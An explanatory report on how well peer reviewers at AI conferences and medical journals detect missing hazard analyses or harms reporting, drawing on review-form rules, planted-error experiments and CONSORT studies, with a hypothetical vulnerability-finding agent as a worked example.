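# Can peer review catch missing hazard analysis in AI research?

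## What would it mean for a referee to catch a missing hazard analysis?

In peer review, researchers in a field, called referees or reviewers, read a paper and advise on it before a journal or conference publishes it. The most important venues in artificial intelligence are annual conferences, above all NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their referees mainly judge whether a result is sound, new and significant. In recent years the conferences have also asked authors and referees to think about harm.

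Some AI papers describe work that could hurt people but include no useful analysis of how. Whether referees would notice the omission depends partly on what the paper should have included.

### The parts of a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a systematic account of how a piece of work could cause harm, how likely and how severe the harm is, and what reduces it. The practice comes from safety-critical engineering. *Hazard Analysis*, a page by IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability that the hazard causes harm multiplied by the severity of that harm. IEEE confines hazard analysis to finding and describing hazards, and treats estimating and reducing risk as later steps. Someone deciding whether a paper is safe to publish needs all of these steps, which is a reason to use the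 term broadly.

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, applied the method to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. For each hazard they recorded what would trigger it, what its effects would be, which controls might help and how to check that the controls worked. They also rated each hazard before and after the controls for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one entry, a programmer gives Codex buggy code and gets back code with more bugs, which leaves users' systems insecure. They rated this hazard 2B, which on their scale means stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. With automated code checks, extra training and better documentation, the rating fell only to 2C, a level at which senior managers must still decide whether to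 accept the risk.

To apply the same exercise to a conference submission, suppose a team submits a paper on an AI agent it has built. The agent reads a program's source code, finds security vulnerabilities and writes working attacks to prove they are real. The team plans to release the agent's code.

| Part | What the invented paper would need to contain |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent finds exploitable flaws in software that many people rely on |
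| Path to harm | A criminal downloads the agent, finds a flaw before the software's maintainers do, and breaks into systems that run it |
| Likelihood | How many attackers would use the agent, how often, and with what success, compared with the tools they already have |
| Severity | The loss from one successful attack, and whether places such as hospitals run the software |
| Mitigation | Telling maintainers about flaws before publication; withholding the part that writes attacks |
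| Remaining risk | Others could rebuild the withheld part from the paper, and some maintainers will be slow to fix their software |

USENIX, which runs a leading computer security conference, discusses nearly this case in its ethics guidelines, where the example is program analysis that speeds up the search for vulnerabilities and so can help both defenders and adversaries. It expects authors to describe the harms they have mitigated and those they have not, and to explain why they decided to publish.

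Likelihood is the hardest row to fill in. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying these by the damage per success gives the expected damage per year. With made-up numbers, 200 attackers who each make 10 attempts, succeed 5% of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success would do $5 million of damage a year. If the agent raised these figures to 300 attackers, 15 attempts and a 10% success rate, the total would be $22.5 million, even with the damage per success unchanged.

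Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of the time raised total risk in seven of their nine attack scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and it would be unreasonable to require such a model from every conference paper. Still, the breakdown is useful to a referee, because an analysis that considered only whether attacks succeed more often would miss the possibility that many more people attempt them.

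### Silence, gaps and denials

Some papers don't need a hazard analysis. Under ICML's *Publication Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, with some leeway for risks from general-purpose methods. The vulnerability agent clearly falls under this rule. A faster way to multiply matrices probably does not, even though attackers could also benefit from it. Many papers fall between these two, and sensible referees could disagree about whether they are missing anything.

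The most obvious failure is a paper that needs a hazard analysis but doesn't include one. To catch this, a referee has to ask whether the paper needs an analysis and then look for it. The search itself takes a few minutes and requires no special knowledge.

A gap in an existing hazard analysis is harder to catch. If the vulnerability paper carefully discusses the danger of flooding volunteer maintainers with false reports but never mentions attackers, the referee can spot the omission only by comparing the discussion with an independent list of hazards. Such a list is difficult to make because, as IEEE notes, components that are harmless individually can be hazardous in combination, and the possible sequences of failure multiply as systems grow. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend giving the job to a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law. A conference referee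 works alone and may know only one of those subjects.

A paper may also offer only a bare denial, such as "we foresee no negative impacts", without the analysis that would justify it. A partial analysis gives a referee some reasoning to build on. For example, a referee who reads about false reports to maintainers may start to wonder who else could be running the agent. A denial provides no such starting point, so to object, the referee must do the authors' analysis from scratch. The denial is also true of many papers, so a referee who has rightly accepted it many times has little reason to question it in the next one.

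This ranking is inferred from what each task demands of a referee, and it has exceptions. For example, a denial in the vulnerability paper would look absurd to most security researchers and might draw more objections than silence. The ranking is more plausible for hazards that a referee would not think of unprompted.

### From submission to decision

Suppose the team leaves out the hazard analysis and submits to NeurIPS under the 2026 rules. Every submission must include a checklist with questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact. If the checklist is missing, NeurIPS rejects the paper without full review. This rule does little to catch a missing analysis, because authors may answer "No" or "N/A" with a sentence or two of justification, and such answers are generally not grounds for rejection.

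The paper then goes to its referees, about three at ICML. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material, but does not require referees to read that material. A referee who finds no hazard analysis in the main text might therefore report it as missing when it is in an appendix, or might wrongly assume that an appendix covers it.

The review form gives referees their most direct chance to notice a missing hazard analysis. ICML asks whether the authors have adequately discussed "the limitations and potential negative societal impact of their work". A referee who thinks they have need only enter "yes", but otherwise must write suggestions for improvement. Because the question combines limitations with societal impact, a frank account of the agent's weak results on one programming language could earn a "yes" even if the paper doesn't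 discuss misuse. A referee who notices the omission has some leverage, since both conferences describe their two highest scores as being for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations.

Referees can also raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to specialist ethics reviewers. According to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), this second round happens only when someone on the programme committee flags a concern, so the specialists would not see the vulnerability paper unless someone flagged it. They mainly assess the flagged concern, though they may add others.

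Even a referee who spots the omission may have no reason to involve the specialists. NeurIPS tells referees to request ethics review when they are unsure, and to take clear concerns straight to the area chair, who oversees a paper's referees and recommends a decision. One of its two examples of a clear concern is a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications", where dual use means that a method can serve both good and harmful ends. Under these rules, ordinary referees and area chairs handle the most obvious cases of missing hazard analysis, and they must judge whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper.

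Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a summary of the points that could change the decision. An area chair who knows the paper well may catch something that every referee missed. But the area chair may also leave out a referee's one line about misuse when it appears among several complaints about experiments.

The authors then respond in writing. Neither conference accepts a revised paper at this stage, so authors who concede the point can only describe or promise an analysis. After further discussion, the area chair makes a recommendation, which more senior chairs review. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs, who run the process, can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

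Authors may not keep a promise they made during review once their paper is accepted. NeurIPS expects authors to update the final version in response to the reviews, but ICML leaves changes that referees suggest optional. If the paper is rejected, the authors can submit it to another conference. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that the new referees may never learn of the earlier concern and may not raise it themselves.

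### Counting catches and false alarms

Four numbers describe how well referees catch missing hazard analyses. In a hypothetical set of 100 submissions, 20 lack a hazard analysis they need.

| | Needed analysis missing | No such omission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee flags an omission | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Referee flags nothing | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of submissions that have the fault, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of faulty papers that the referee flags, here 6 of 20, or 30%. Specificity is the share of sound papers that the referee does not flag, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Both measures can describe one referee or a whole panel, and a panel that flags a paper whenever any member does will usually have higher sensitivity than its members have alone.

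How much to trust a flag depends on how common the fault is. In the table, 6 of the 10 flags are correct. If only 5% of papers had the fault, the same referee would on average raise 1.5 correct flags and 4.75 false ones per 100 papers, so about three in four flags would be wrong. An area chair who had seen many false flags might well start to discount flags in general.

The base rate, meaning the share of AI papers that should be flagged, is unknown and cannot be calculated from records of flags. Nishi and colleagues found ethics flags on 2,498 of 47,893 ICLR submissions, about 5%. That figure counts only the papers that somebody flagged, which are the top row of the table, and it includes flags for every kind of ethical concern.

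Kappa measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose the columns of the table recorded a second referee's flags instead of the truth. The two referees would then agree on 82 papers, the 6 that both flag and the 76 that neither does. One referee flags 10% of papers and the other 20%, so they would agree on 74% by chance (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. The 82% is high mainly because both referees leave most papers unflagged. Even a high kappa would not prove that the referees are right, since both can overlook the same omissions.

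### Noticing, reporting and acting

The word "catch" can refer to three events. A referee notices that the analysis is missing. The referee reports it in the review, to the area chair, or through an ethics flag. Someone then acts on the report, and the paper gains an analysis or the decision changes. Suppose a referee noticed the fault in 10 of the 20 faulty papers above, reported it in 6, and 3 of those reports led to such a change. The detection rate is then 50%, 30% or 15%, depending on which event one counts.

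In most studies, researchers can observe only what referees write down, not what they notice. A referee may see that a hazard analysis is missing and say nothing, perhaps because the gap seems minor next to a flawed experiment or because ethics seems like someone else's job. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 ICLR papers with ethics flags, and in most of them only one of three to five referees had raised the concern. The histories don't show whether the others missed it or kept quiet. Training might help referees who miss such concerns, while those who keep quiet may need a review form that makes it harder to say nothing.

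We also need to define what counts as acting on a referee's concern. Nishi and colleagues followed 446 papers that received an ethics flag at ICLR, were rejected or withdrawn, and later appeared elsewhere. In 217 the authors made no visible change related to the concern, in 153 they mainly changed the wording, including how they discussed harms, and in 76 they changed methods or procedures. The study's headline result is that 83% left the methods and procedures at issue unchanged. That standard is too strict for a missing hazard analysis, because new text about harms is much of what the referee was asking for. Some of the 153 might count as successes, but counting them all would be too generous, because an author can respond to the referee by simply denying, without analysis, that the work is hazardous.

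No published study appears to have given referees AI papers with the hazard analysis removed and counted how many objected, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Planted-error studies, which send referees manuscripts with known faults, are a good measure of how often referees report a fault, but the faults are usually in methods or statistics. Research on medical trials is closer in subject, because journals have agreed lists of what a trial must report about harms and researchers can check what referees said when items were missing. Studies of referee agreement report kappa, mostly for judgements of overall quality. Ethics review at AI conferences covers the relevant papers and referees, but its records include only papers that someone flagged, so they leave out those where everyone missed the omission.

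## How many planted errors do referees find?

Medical journals ran the best-known planted-error studies in the 1990s and early 2000s. In the three with the most usable counts, the average referee reported between a quarter and about a third of the more serious errors.

### The experiments of the 1990s

Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson (1994), in *Multiple Blinded Reviews of the Same Two Manuscripts*, sent Scandinavian referees two invented medical papers with flawed methods. Each referee received one paper in English and the other in a Scandinavian language. One of the papers got better marks in English, although both versions had the same flaws. Nylenna and colleagues mainly wanted to compare languages and types of referee, so later studies are better guides to how much referees miss.

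Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a paper about a fake trial of a migraine treatment and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. About 200 referees for the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* reviewed it. On average they missed about two thirds of the major errors and more than three quarters of the minor ones. About 68% did not notice that the results did not support the paper's conclusions. Referees need no outside knowledge to spot that error, since the results and the conclusions are both in the paper.

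In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn published an experiment at the BMJ, a general medical journal, testing whether referees write better reviews when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports. To measure quality, they took a paper that the BMJ had accepted but not yet printed, added eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to about 400 referees. Just over half replied. The average referee reported about two of the eight errors, and neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures raised that number.

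Individual referees varied widely around the average. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retells the experiment as an imaginary conversation between an editor and Socrates. In this account, a few referees commented on four or five errors, more found one or two, and "quite a lot didn't detect any". An editor who sent the paper to only two or three of these referees could have received a useful critique or almost nothing.

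### The BMJ training trial

The largest of these experiments also took place at the BMJ. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) considered 1,256 of the journal's referees, of whom 609 agreed to take part. The researchers chose three published randomised trials about ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper.

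Referees had three weeks for each review and received the BMJ's standard guidance but no pay. They knew the papers were part of a study. Two researchers independently counted the major errors reported in each review, without knowing who had written it or whether that person had been trained. Their counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91 where 1 would be perfect, so disagreement over what counts as reporting an error had little effect on the results.

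Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, later analysed which errors 607 referees detected. The average referee reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Referees did worse on the five minor errors, for which Houghton (2022) gives averages from 0.85 to 1.09 in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the quality of academic journals.

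| Study | Manuscript | Planted errors | Share the average referee reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | Invented drug trial | 10 major, 13 minor | About 34% of major, 23% of minor |
| Godlee and colleagues | Accepted paper with errors added | 8 | About 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Three published trials with errors added | 9 major, 5 minor in each | 29–33% of major, 17–22% of minor |

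These figures may overstate how many errors referees in general find. More than half of the people the BMJ considered never joined the trial, and those who joined may have been keener than the rest. Referees who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the averages for the second and third papers come from a somewhat better group.

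Training helped a little. After reviewing the first paper, one group of referees attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package by post, and a control group got no training. Both kinds of training covered what the BMJ's editors wanted from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial, the type of paper the referees then reviewed.

| Group | Major errors reported, paper 2 | Major errors reported, paper 3 | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
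|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 of 9 | 2.71 of 9 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 of 9 | 3.18 of 9 | 84% |
| Self-taught | 3.14 of 9 | 3.37 of 9 | 92% |

On the second paper, referees with the self-taught package reported one more major error than the control group, a large relative gain, but they still missed almost two thirds of the major errors. About six months later the gap was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the referees' scores on the first paper and the number of comparisons.

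The gap between the trained referees and the control group shrank between the second and third papers because the control group's average rose more. The trained referees' averages also rose slightly, which suggests they had not forgotten what they learned. Perhaps the control group learned from practice, or lost some of its weaker members. Later research has not made the case for short training much stronger. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assembles evidence on health, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

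### Which errors did they find?

For a missing hazard analysis, the relevant figure is the chance that a referee reports one particular fault. Referees reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, so the average chance of catching any one of them was 29%, but some were much easier to catch than others.

Referees reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. A randomised trial is supposed to let chance decide which patients get which treatment, so a biased procedure defeats its purpose. For each paper, Schroter and colleagues found that more than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. If about half of all referees reported it in the first paper, the average detection rate for the other eight errors was only 26%.

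As well as mistakes, the planted errors included omissions, such as a missing sample-size calculation, which is used to work out in advance how many participants a trial needs. In every paper, referees reported biased randomisation more often than any other error, so fewer must have reported the missing calculation. This is weak evidence that omissions are harder to see, because biased randomisation is also more damaging, and a referee who noticed both might have mentioned only the worse one.

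Schroter and colleagues warn editors particularly against relying on referees to find errors "concerned with the context of study." This may be the trial's most relevant finding for AI papers. A referee can find a biased procedure by following the paper's account of what the researchers did. To find a missing hazard analysis or an error of context, such as a poor justification for doing the study, the referee has to compare the paper with the world outside it.

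Referees' totals also varied more than luck would explain. If every referee had the same 29% chance of reporting each of the nine errors, independently of the rest, the standard deviation of their totals would be √(9 × 0.287 × 0.713), or about 1.4. Houghton reports 1.9 for the first paper, so the variance was nearly twice what would be expected by chance. Some referees were evidently more thorough than others, or more willing to write everything down.

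### Rejecting a paper without finding its faults

Referees who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. Baxt and colleagues give the clearest breakdown.

| Recommendation | Referees | Major errors reported | Minor errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

The obvious explanation is that referees who notice more faults think less of the paper. Even those who recommended rejection reported well under half of the major errors, and only 15 referees recommended acceptance. The BMJ trial produced a similar result. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate verdict for the first paper, and 70% of the referees who stayed in the trial recommended it, as did 58% of those who later dropped out.

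An editor who only wants to keep bad papers out of a journal therefore gets more help from referees than you would expect from the error counts. Finding one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so it doesn't matter much if the referee misses the other eight.

This helps little when the fault is a missing hazard analysis. Referees could rightly reject the paper on the vulnerability-finding agent from the previous section for its weak experiments, without mentioning criminal use. The authors could then fix the experiments and submit the paper elsewhere, still without a hazard analysis.

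The rejection rates have another weakness as evidence. Every manuscript in these trials was bad, so a referee who rejected everything would have had a perfect record. Training raised the share of referees who recommended rejection, but it may have made them harsher towards all papers. To find out, the BMJ would have had to send some referees the same papers without the planted errors. Because it didn't, the trial could measure sensitivity but not specificity.

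### Did referees notice more than they wrote down?

The most serious objection to the low counts is that a referee may stop listing faults once a paper clearly deserves rejection. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, says she did this as an unwitting subject in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors, apparently the one by Godlee and colleagues. According to letters by Greenhalgh and Wells to the magazine *Times Higher Education*, she told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one.

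Greenhalgh suspects that many other referees also chose to "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and get back to work. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their referees may have stopped early too. The counts are therefore a lower limit on the errors referees noticed, and the question is how far they fall below the true figure.

In the study by Baxt and colleagues, referees who did not recommend rejection reported only 30% of the major errors. Stopping early is a poor explanation for that figure, because a referee who asks for revisions has a good reason to list every fault for the authors to fix. This is only a partial test of that explanation, though, since these referees may have asked for revisions because they had noticed fewer errors.

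To estimate roughly how much early stopping could matter, suppose generously that everyone who rejected the invented migraine paper had noticed twice as many major errors as they reported, 78% instead of 39%. The average across all the referees would then rise from 34% to 57%, so they would still have missed more than four in ten major errors.

Early stopping could also make referees less likely to report some faults than others. Greenhalgh listed fatal flaws, which is sensible when time is limited, but a missing hazard analysis would rarely be on such a list.

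### Did referees behave normally?

The referees in the BMJ training trial knew they were in a study. Schroter and colleagues note that this may have led them to put less effort into an artificial task, or more effort because they expected scrutiny. A few searched the literature and found the original articles. Some of these referees assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had altered their copy and looked harder for errors.

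Greenhalgh did not know that the paper was a test, and the average referee in the BMJ experiment by Godlee and colleagues reported about 25% of the errors. The volunteers in the later BMJ trial knew about the test and reported 29% to 33%. The papers and errors differed, so the small gap could have several causes. Still, if knowing about the test had badly distorted the results, one might expect a larger gap.

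However, testing referees secretly can anger them. When the BMJ told the referees in the earlier experiment what it had done, some felt tricked and sent angry letters, according to Martyn. Researchers who plant errors must either deceive people who work for free or study only those who agree to be tested.

The number of planted errors is also unnatural, since the BMJ's referees do not normally see papers with nine major faults. A referee who is busy explaining five of them may not look for the rest. A single fault in an otherwise good paper would have less competition for the referee's attention, but the referee would also have less reason to be suspicious. None of the three experiments compared a manuscript containing one error with the same manuscript containing many, so they do not show which effect is larger.

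Greenhalgh's broader complaint is that the BMJ treated refereeing as the technical job of spotting errors, when she sees it as a matter of interpretation and judgement. She is right that a count of planted errors leaves out much of a review's value, since a referee who reported none of the nine might still have explained why the study asked the wrong question. Her complaint matters less for this report, because whether a required analysis is missing is closer to a technical question, at least when the whole analysis is absent.

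### From medical trials to AI papers

All of these studies are more than twenty years old and used medical papers. Schroter and colleagues caution that their results may not apply even to other kinds of medical study. No experiment since 2020 appears to have planted errors in computer science papers and counted how many of the errors human conference referees reported. We can therefore only estimate a figure for AI by extrapolating from the medical experiments.

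One reason to expect referees of AI papers to do worse is that the BMJ tested medical referees on their main job, appraising a trial's methods. Researchers had also agreed for decades that randomisation must be unbiased. Harm is a side issue for referees of AI papers, and many have no training in how software causes it. They may also regard a missing hazard analysis as a minor fault, and the BMJ referees reported only about one in five of the errors that the study's researchers classed as minor.

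The review form is the main reason to expect referees to do better at catching missing hazard analysis. A direct question about societal impact, like ICML's, could prompt a referee to look for something they would otherwise forget, especially when the paper doesn't discuss harm. The BMJ's referees had no such prompt for each planted error.

A reasonable starting estimate, before allowing for the form, is that one referee would report a missing hazard analysis in 20% to 35% of the papers that need one. This range matches the BMJ trial, where referees found roughly 20% of minor errors and about 35% of major ones. Any estimate of how much a direct question would raise the rate is a guess. The lower end seems more likely for papers with a partial analysis or a bare denial.

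## How often do referees notice that required harms reporting is missing?

Missing harms reporting in medical trials is a closer comparison for missing hazard analysis than planted errors are. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, includes an item on reporting a treatment's harms, which many trial reports do not fully meet. In the most relevant study, the harms reporting was queried during ordinary peer review in about 10% of the papers where it was incomplete.

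### The COBPeer study

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, examined the manuscripts first submitted for 119 trial reports published in 24 medical journals. An average of 2.5 referees had reviewed each manuscript before anyone planned this study of peer review, so they were doing their usual job, unlike the volunteers in the BMJ training trial.

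The study used experienced systematic reviewers, who specialise in finding and combining all the trials on a medical question, to establish what was missing. Working in pairs, they judged each manuscript on eight parts of CONSORT. They marked an item as incomplete only if the gap would be a real barrier to using the trial in a systematic review. Two senior epidemiologists then read the referees' first-round comments. A gap counted as noticed by ordinary review if any referee had raised a concern about the completeness of that item.

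The study also recruited 119 novices, mostly physicians, who had never refereed a trial report. Each took an online training module and then checked one manuscript using COBPeer, a tool that breaks every CONSORT item into specific points. The novices checked whether the manuscript covered each point, and an item was incomplete if any point was missing.

Ordinary review caught 20% of the incomplete items, and the novices caught 86%. In the table, a false alarm is a flag on an item that the paper reported completely.

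| Item | Papers incomplete (of 119) | Ordinary review: caught | Ordinary review: false alarms | Novices: caught | Novices: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 71 | 10% | 25% | 97% | 92% |
| Concealing upcoming treatment assignments | 62 | 8% | 12% | 82% | 28% |
| Definition of outcomes | 58 | 28% | 43% | 95% | 57% |
| Blinding | 51 | 20% | 16% | 57% | 24% |
| Results for outcomes | 48 | 33% | 35% | 94% | 44% |
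| Flow of participants | 39 | 18% | 21% | 92% | 79% |
| Method of randomisation | 38 | 34% | 23% | 76% | 15% |
| Trial registration | 18 | 11% | 12% | 89% | 5% |

The novices had several advantages over the ordinary referees: one narrow task, a tool built for it and the knowledge that they were in a study. The ordinary referees had a whole paper to assess and no particular reason to check these items. Their results are therefore the better guide to what happens with AI papers when referees are not prompted to check.

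Harms reporting was the item that most often fell short, and ordinary review caught the problem in only 7 of 71 papers (9.9%, 95% confidence interval 4.1% to 19.3%). This is the rate for a whole panel of referees. If referees noticed problems independently, with 2.5 referees per panel, each would have had only about a 4% chance of catching this one.

### Were the seven catches real?

Ordinary referees also queried harms reporting in 12 of the 48 papers where it was complete. They were more than twice as likely to query a paper with complete reporting as one with a gap. Of the 19 papers they queried, 7 (37%) had a real gap. A random selection would have done better on average, because 60% of all the papers had a gap.

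One possible explanation is that referees find more to ask about when a paper describes side effects fully. The pattern may also be partly luck. Harms was one of eight items, and the statistical evidence that referees queried it more often in papers that had reported it fully is fairly weak. Across all eight items, ordinary referees queried 20% of those reported incompletely and 23% of those reported completely, which is no clear difference.

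Some of the seven catches may be coincidences, because a referee who asked for more detail on one side effect would get credit even if the paper had left out something else. Referees may therefore have noticed what was missing less than 10% of the time.

The systematic reviewers might instead have been wrong about which papers were complete. Chauvin and colleagues tested this by asking them to recheck all 372 false alarms, from both referees and novices, without telling them who had raised each one. The reviewers changed their minds about eight, none of which concerned harms. But they were judging their own work by their own standard, and a referee could reasonably want more detail than a systematic reviewer needs.

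### When a prompt produces flags on everything

The novices flagged 69 of the 71 papers with incomplete harms reporting (97%), but they also flagged 44 of the 48 complete ones, so their specificity was 8%. A flag raised the probability that a paper had a real gap only slightly, from 60% before review to 61%.

The same performance would be even less useful where the fault is rarer. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 100 AI submissions, 20 lack a hazard analysis they need. Reviewers who matched the novices' rates would flag about 93 of the 100 papers, and roughly four in five of those flags would be wrong.

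The novices were much better at spotting incomplete trial registration details. Medical journals expect researchers to enter a trial in a public register before recruiting patients and to give the registration number in their report. The novices flagged 16 of the 18 papers with incomplete details and only 5 of the other 101, for a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 95%. About three quarters of their flags were correct, even though the fault was a quarter as common as incomplete harms reporting.

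The difference is probably due to the questions. Checking for registration only requires looking for a number, while judging whether a paper has reported harms adequately requires deciding how much is enough. Under the tool's criteria, one missing point made the reporting inadequate, but the systematic reviewers allowed small gaps. The training results also suggest this explanation. In practice exercises, the novices judged every registration extract correctly but only 41% of the harms extracts.

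But difficulty can't explain the ordinary referees' record. They caught 2 of the 18 registration problems, about the same rate as for harms, even though novices found the registration item easy. Eighteen papers is a small sample, but it suggests that most referees were not looking for such problems.

### Manuscripts before and after review

Another way to measure review is to compare a paper's submitted and published versions. Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, did this for 93 trials in a group of open-access medical journals that post every version of a paper along with the referees' reports.

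| Item | Missing from the submitted manuscript | Added by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 (51%) |
| Method of randomisation | 46 | 11 (24%) |
| Sample-size calculation | 41 | 9 (22%) |
| Blinding | 57 | 11 (19%) |
| Concealing upcoming treatment assignments | 59 | 9 (15%) |
| Harms | 62 | 2 (3%) |

These six items were missing 308 times in total, and authors added them 64 times, or about a fifth. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (Moher and Altman, 2015) also describes the study as showing that referees identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. The rate varied very widely between items and was lowest for harms.

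Although harms reporting was added only twice in 62 papers, referees may have noticed more gaps. Hopewell and colleagues did not count referees' comments on harms, so authors may have ignored some requests. But authors rarely refused requests about other items. When referees raised randomisation or blinding, authors improved the text in 27 of 29 manuscripts. A better excuse for not adding harms is that authors cannot report side effects they never recorded, whereas anyone with a registered trial can add its registration number.

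Many referees may also have thought there were no harms to report. Only 27% of these trials tested drugs, and 38% tested counselling or lifestyle programmes, where harm is less obvious. The same could easily happen with AI papers, since a referee who sees no danger in a method won't notice that a hazard analysis is missing.

The registration row shows that authors added registration details to 22 papers, but referees mentioned registration in only 11. In at least half of the 22, then, either someone other than a referee prompted the change or the authors thought of it themselves. If someone else did prompt it, it was most likely the journals' editors, though their comments were mostly unpublished. Hopewell and colleagues needed only 15 to 20 minutes per paper to check the CONSORT items, and they suggest having a trained editorial assistant do this before referees see the manuscript.

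### When a whole discussion is absent

In COBPeer, "incomplete" covered both papers that said too little about harms and papers that said nothing, so it doesn't show what happens when the discussion is missing entirely. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) provides evidence on a different subject. It used software to find sentences in which authors admit weaknesses in their own trial. Of 446 manuscripts, 202 had no such sentences before review, and 63 of those (31%) had at least one afterward.

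This is ten times the rate at which harms reporting appeared in the study by Hopewell and colleagues. The gap makes sense because authors can write a sentence about limitations without any new data, and one sentence was enough to count. Admitting limitations is also a familiar convention that applies to every study. Authors can usually write a hazard analysis after the work is finished, as they can with limitations. But as with harms reporting, a referee has to believe that the work could do harm before a missing analysis looks like a fault.

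The 31% measures how often papers changed, which could be higher or lower than how often referees noticed the omission. Editors may have asked for some of the new sentences, and some authors may have ignored a referee who asked for them.

### Do referees look outside the manuscript?

To find a missing hazard, a referee has to look beyond the manuscript. Checking a clinical trial against its register entry also requires this, but it is much easier because the register records which outcome the researchers planned to measure. A referee who opens the register can see whether the researchers later switched to an outcome with more favorable results.

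Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed trial authors and referees for three medical journals. Of the 676 respondents who had recently refereed a trial, 34% said they had looked at the register. Nearly nine in ten of those said they mentioned any discrepancies in their review.

The referees' survey answers are hard to reconcile with what referees did in the COBPeer study, which also tracked switched outcomes. If a third of referees look for switches and nine in ten of those report what they find, a panel of 2.5 referees should report about 60% of them, assuming that its members act independently. Referees in ordinary review reported 4 of 36, or 11%. Part of the gap may arise because some switches were subtle, such as a changed time frame, and because the two groups of referees worked for different journals. But only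 37.5% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and keener referees may have been more likely to reply. Mathieu and colleagues think that their figure may be too high. Surveys that ask AI referees whether they consider societal harm may also give inflated figures.

The most common reasons for not looking were that the manuscript gave no registration number and that the referee had no time. A few assumed that the journal had already checked. Only 7% of the recent referees thought referees should check that a trial was registered, while about three quarters thought an editor should.

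Referees seem somewhat less indifferent to harms reporting. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, asked 203 referees to rank 36 tasks. Checking that a paper adequately reports adverse events came 12th, ahead of checking the CONSORT items in general (28th) and comparing the paper with the register (32nd). So referees can rank harms reporting in the top third of their tasks even though peer review catches a tenth of the gaps. Lack of time may be part of the reason, since a referee who works through the tasks in ranked order has 11 others to do first.

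### From trial harms to AI hazards

Like referees of AI papers, the COBPeer referees worked unpaid in panels of two or three, had to look for harms while also doing their main task of judging the research, and had not been told that anyone would count what they missed. The 10% figure is therefore a better starting point for AI than the planted-error results, but several differences between the two settings could make the rate for AI higher or lower.

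All of the journals in the COBPeer study endorsed CONSORT, so referees could look up what a trial should report about harms. But in the 2015 survey, only 29% of journals clearly asked referees to check the CONSORT items. The situation is roughly reversed at AI conferences. ICML asks every referee about societal impact on its review form, but AI has no equally specific and widely accepted list of what a hazard analysis must contain.

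Even if the question on ICML's form makes more referees check, their answers may not be informative, because "adequately discussed" is a matter of degree, like the harms item that novices flagged in almost every paper. Referees of AI papers may well make the opposite mistake, since "yes" is the easier answer on the form. They could probably answer more reliably if the form asked whether the paper contains a hazard analysis at all, which is closer to the registration item, but a worthless paragraph would pass.

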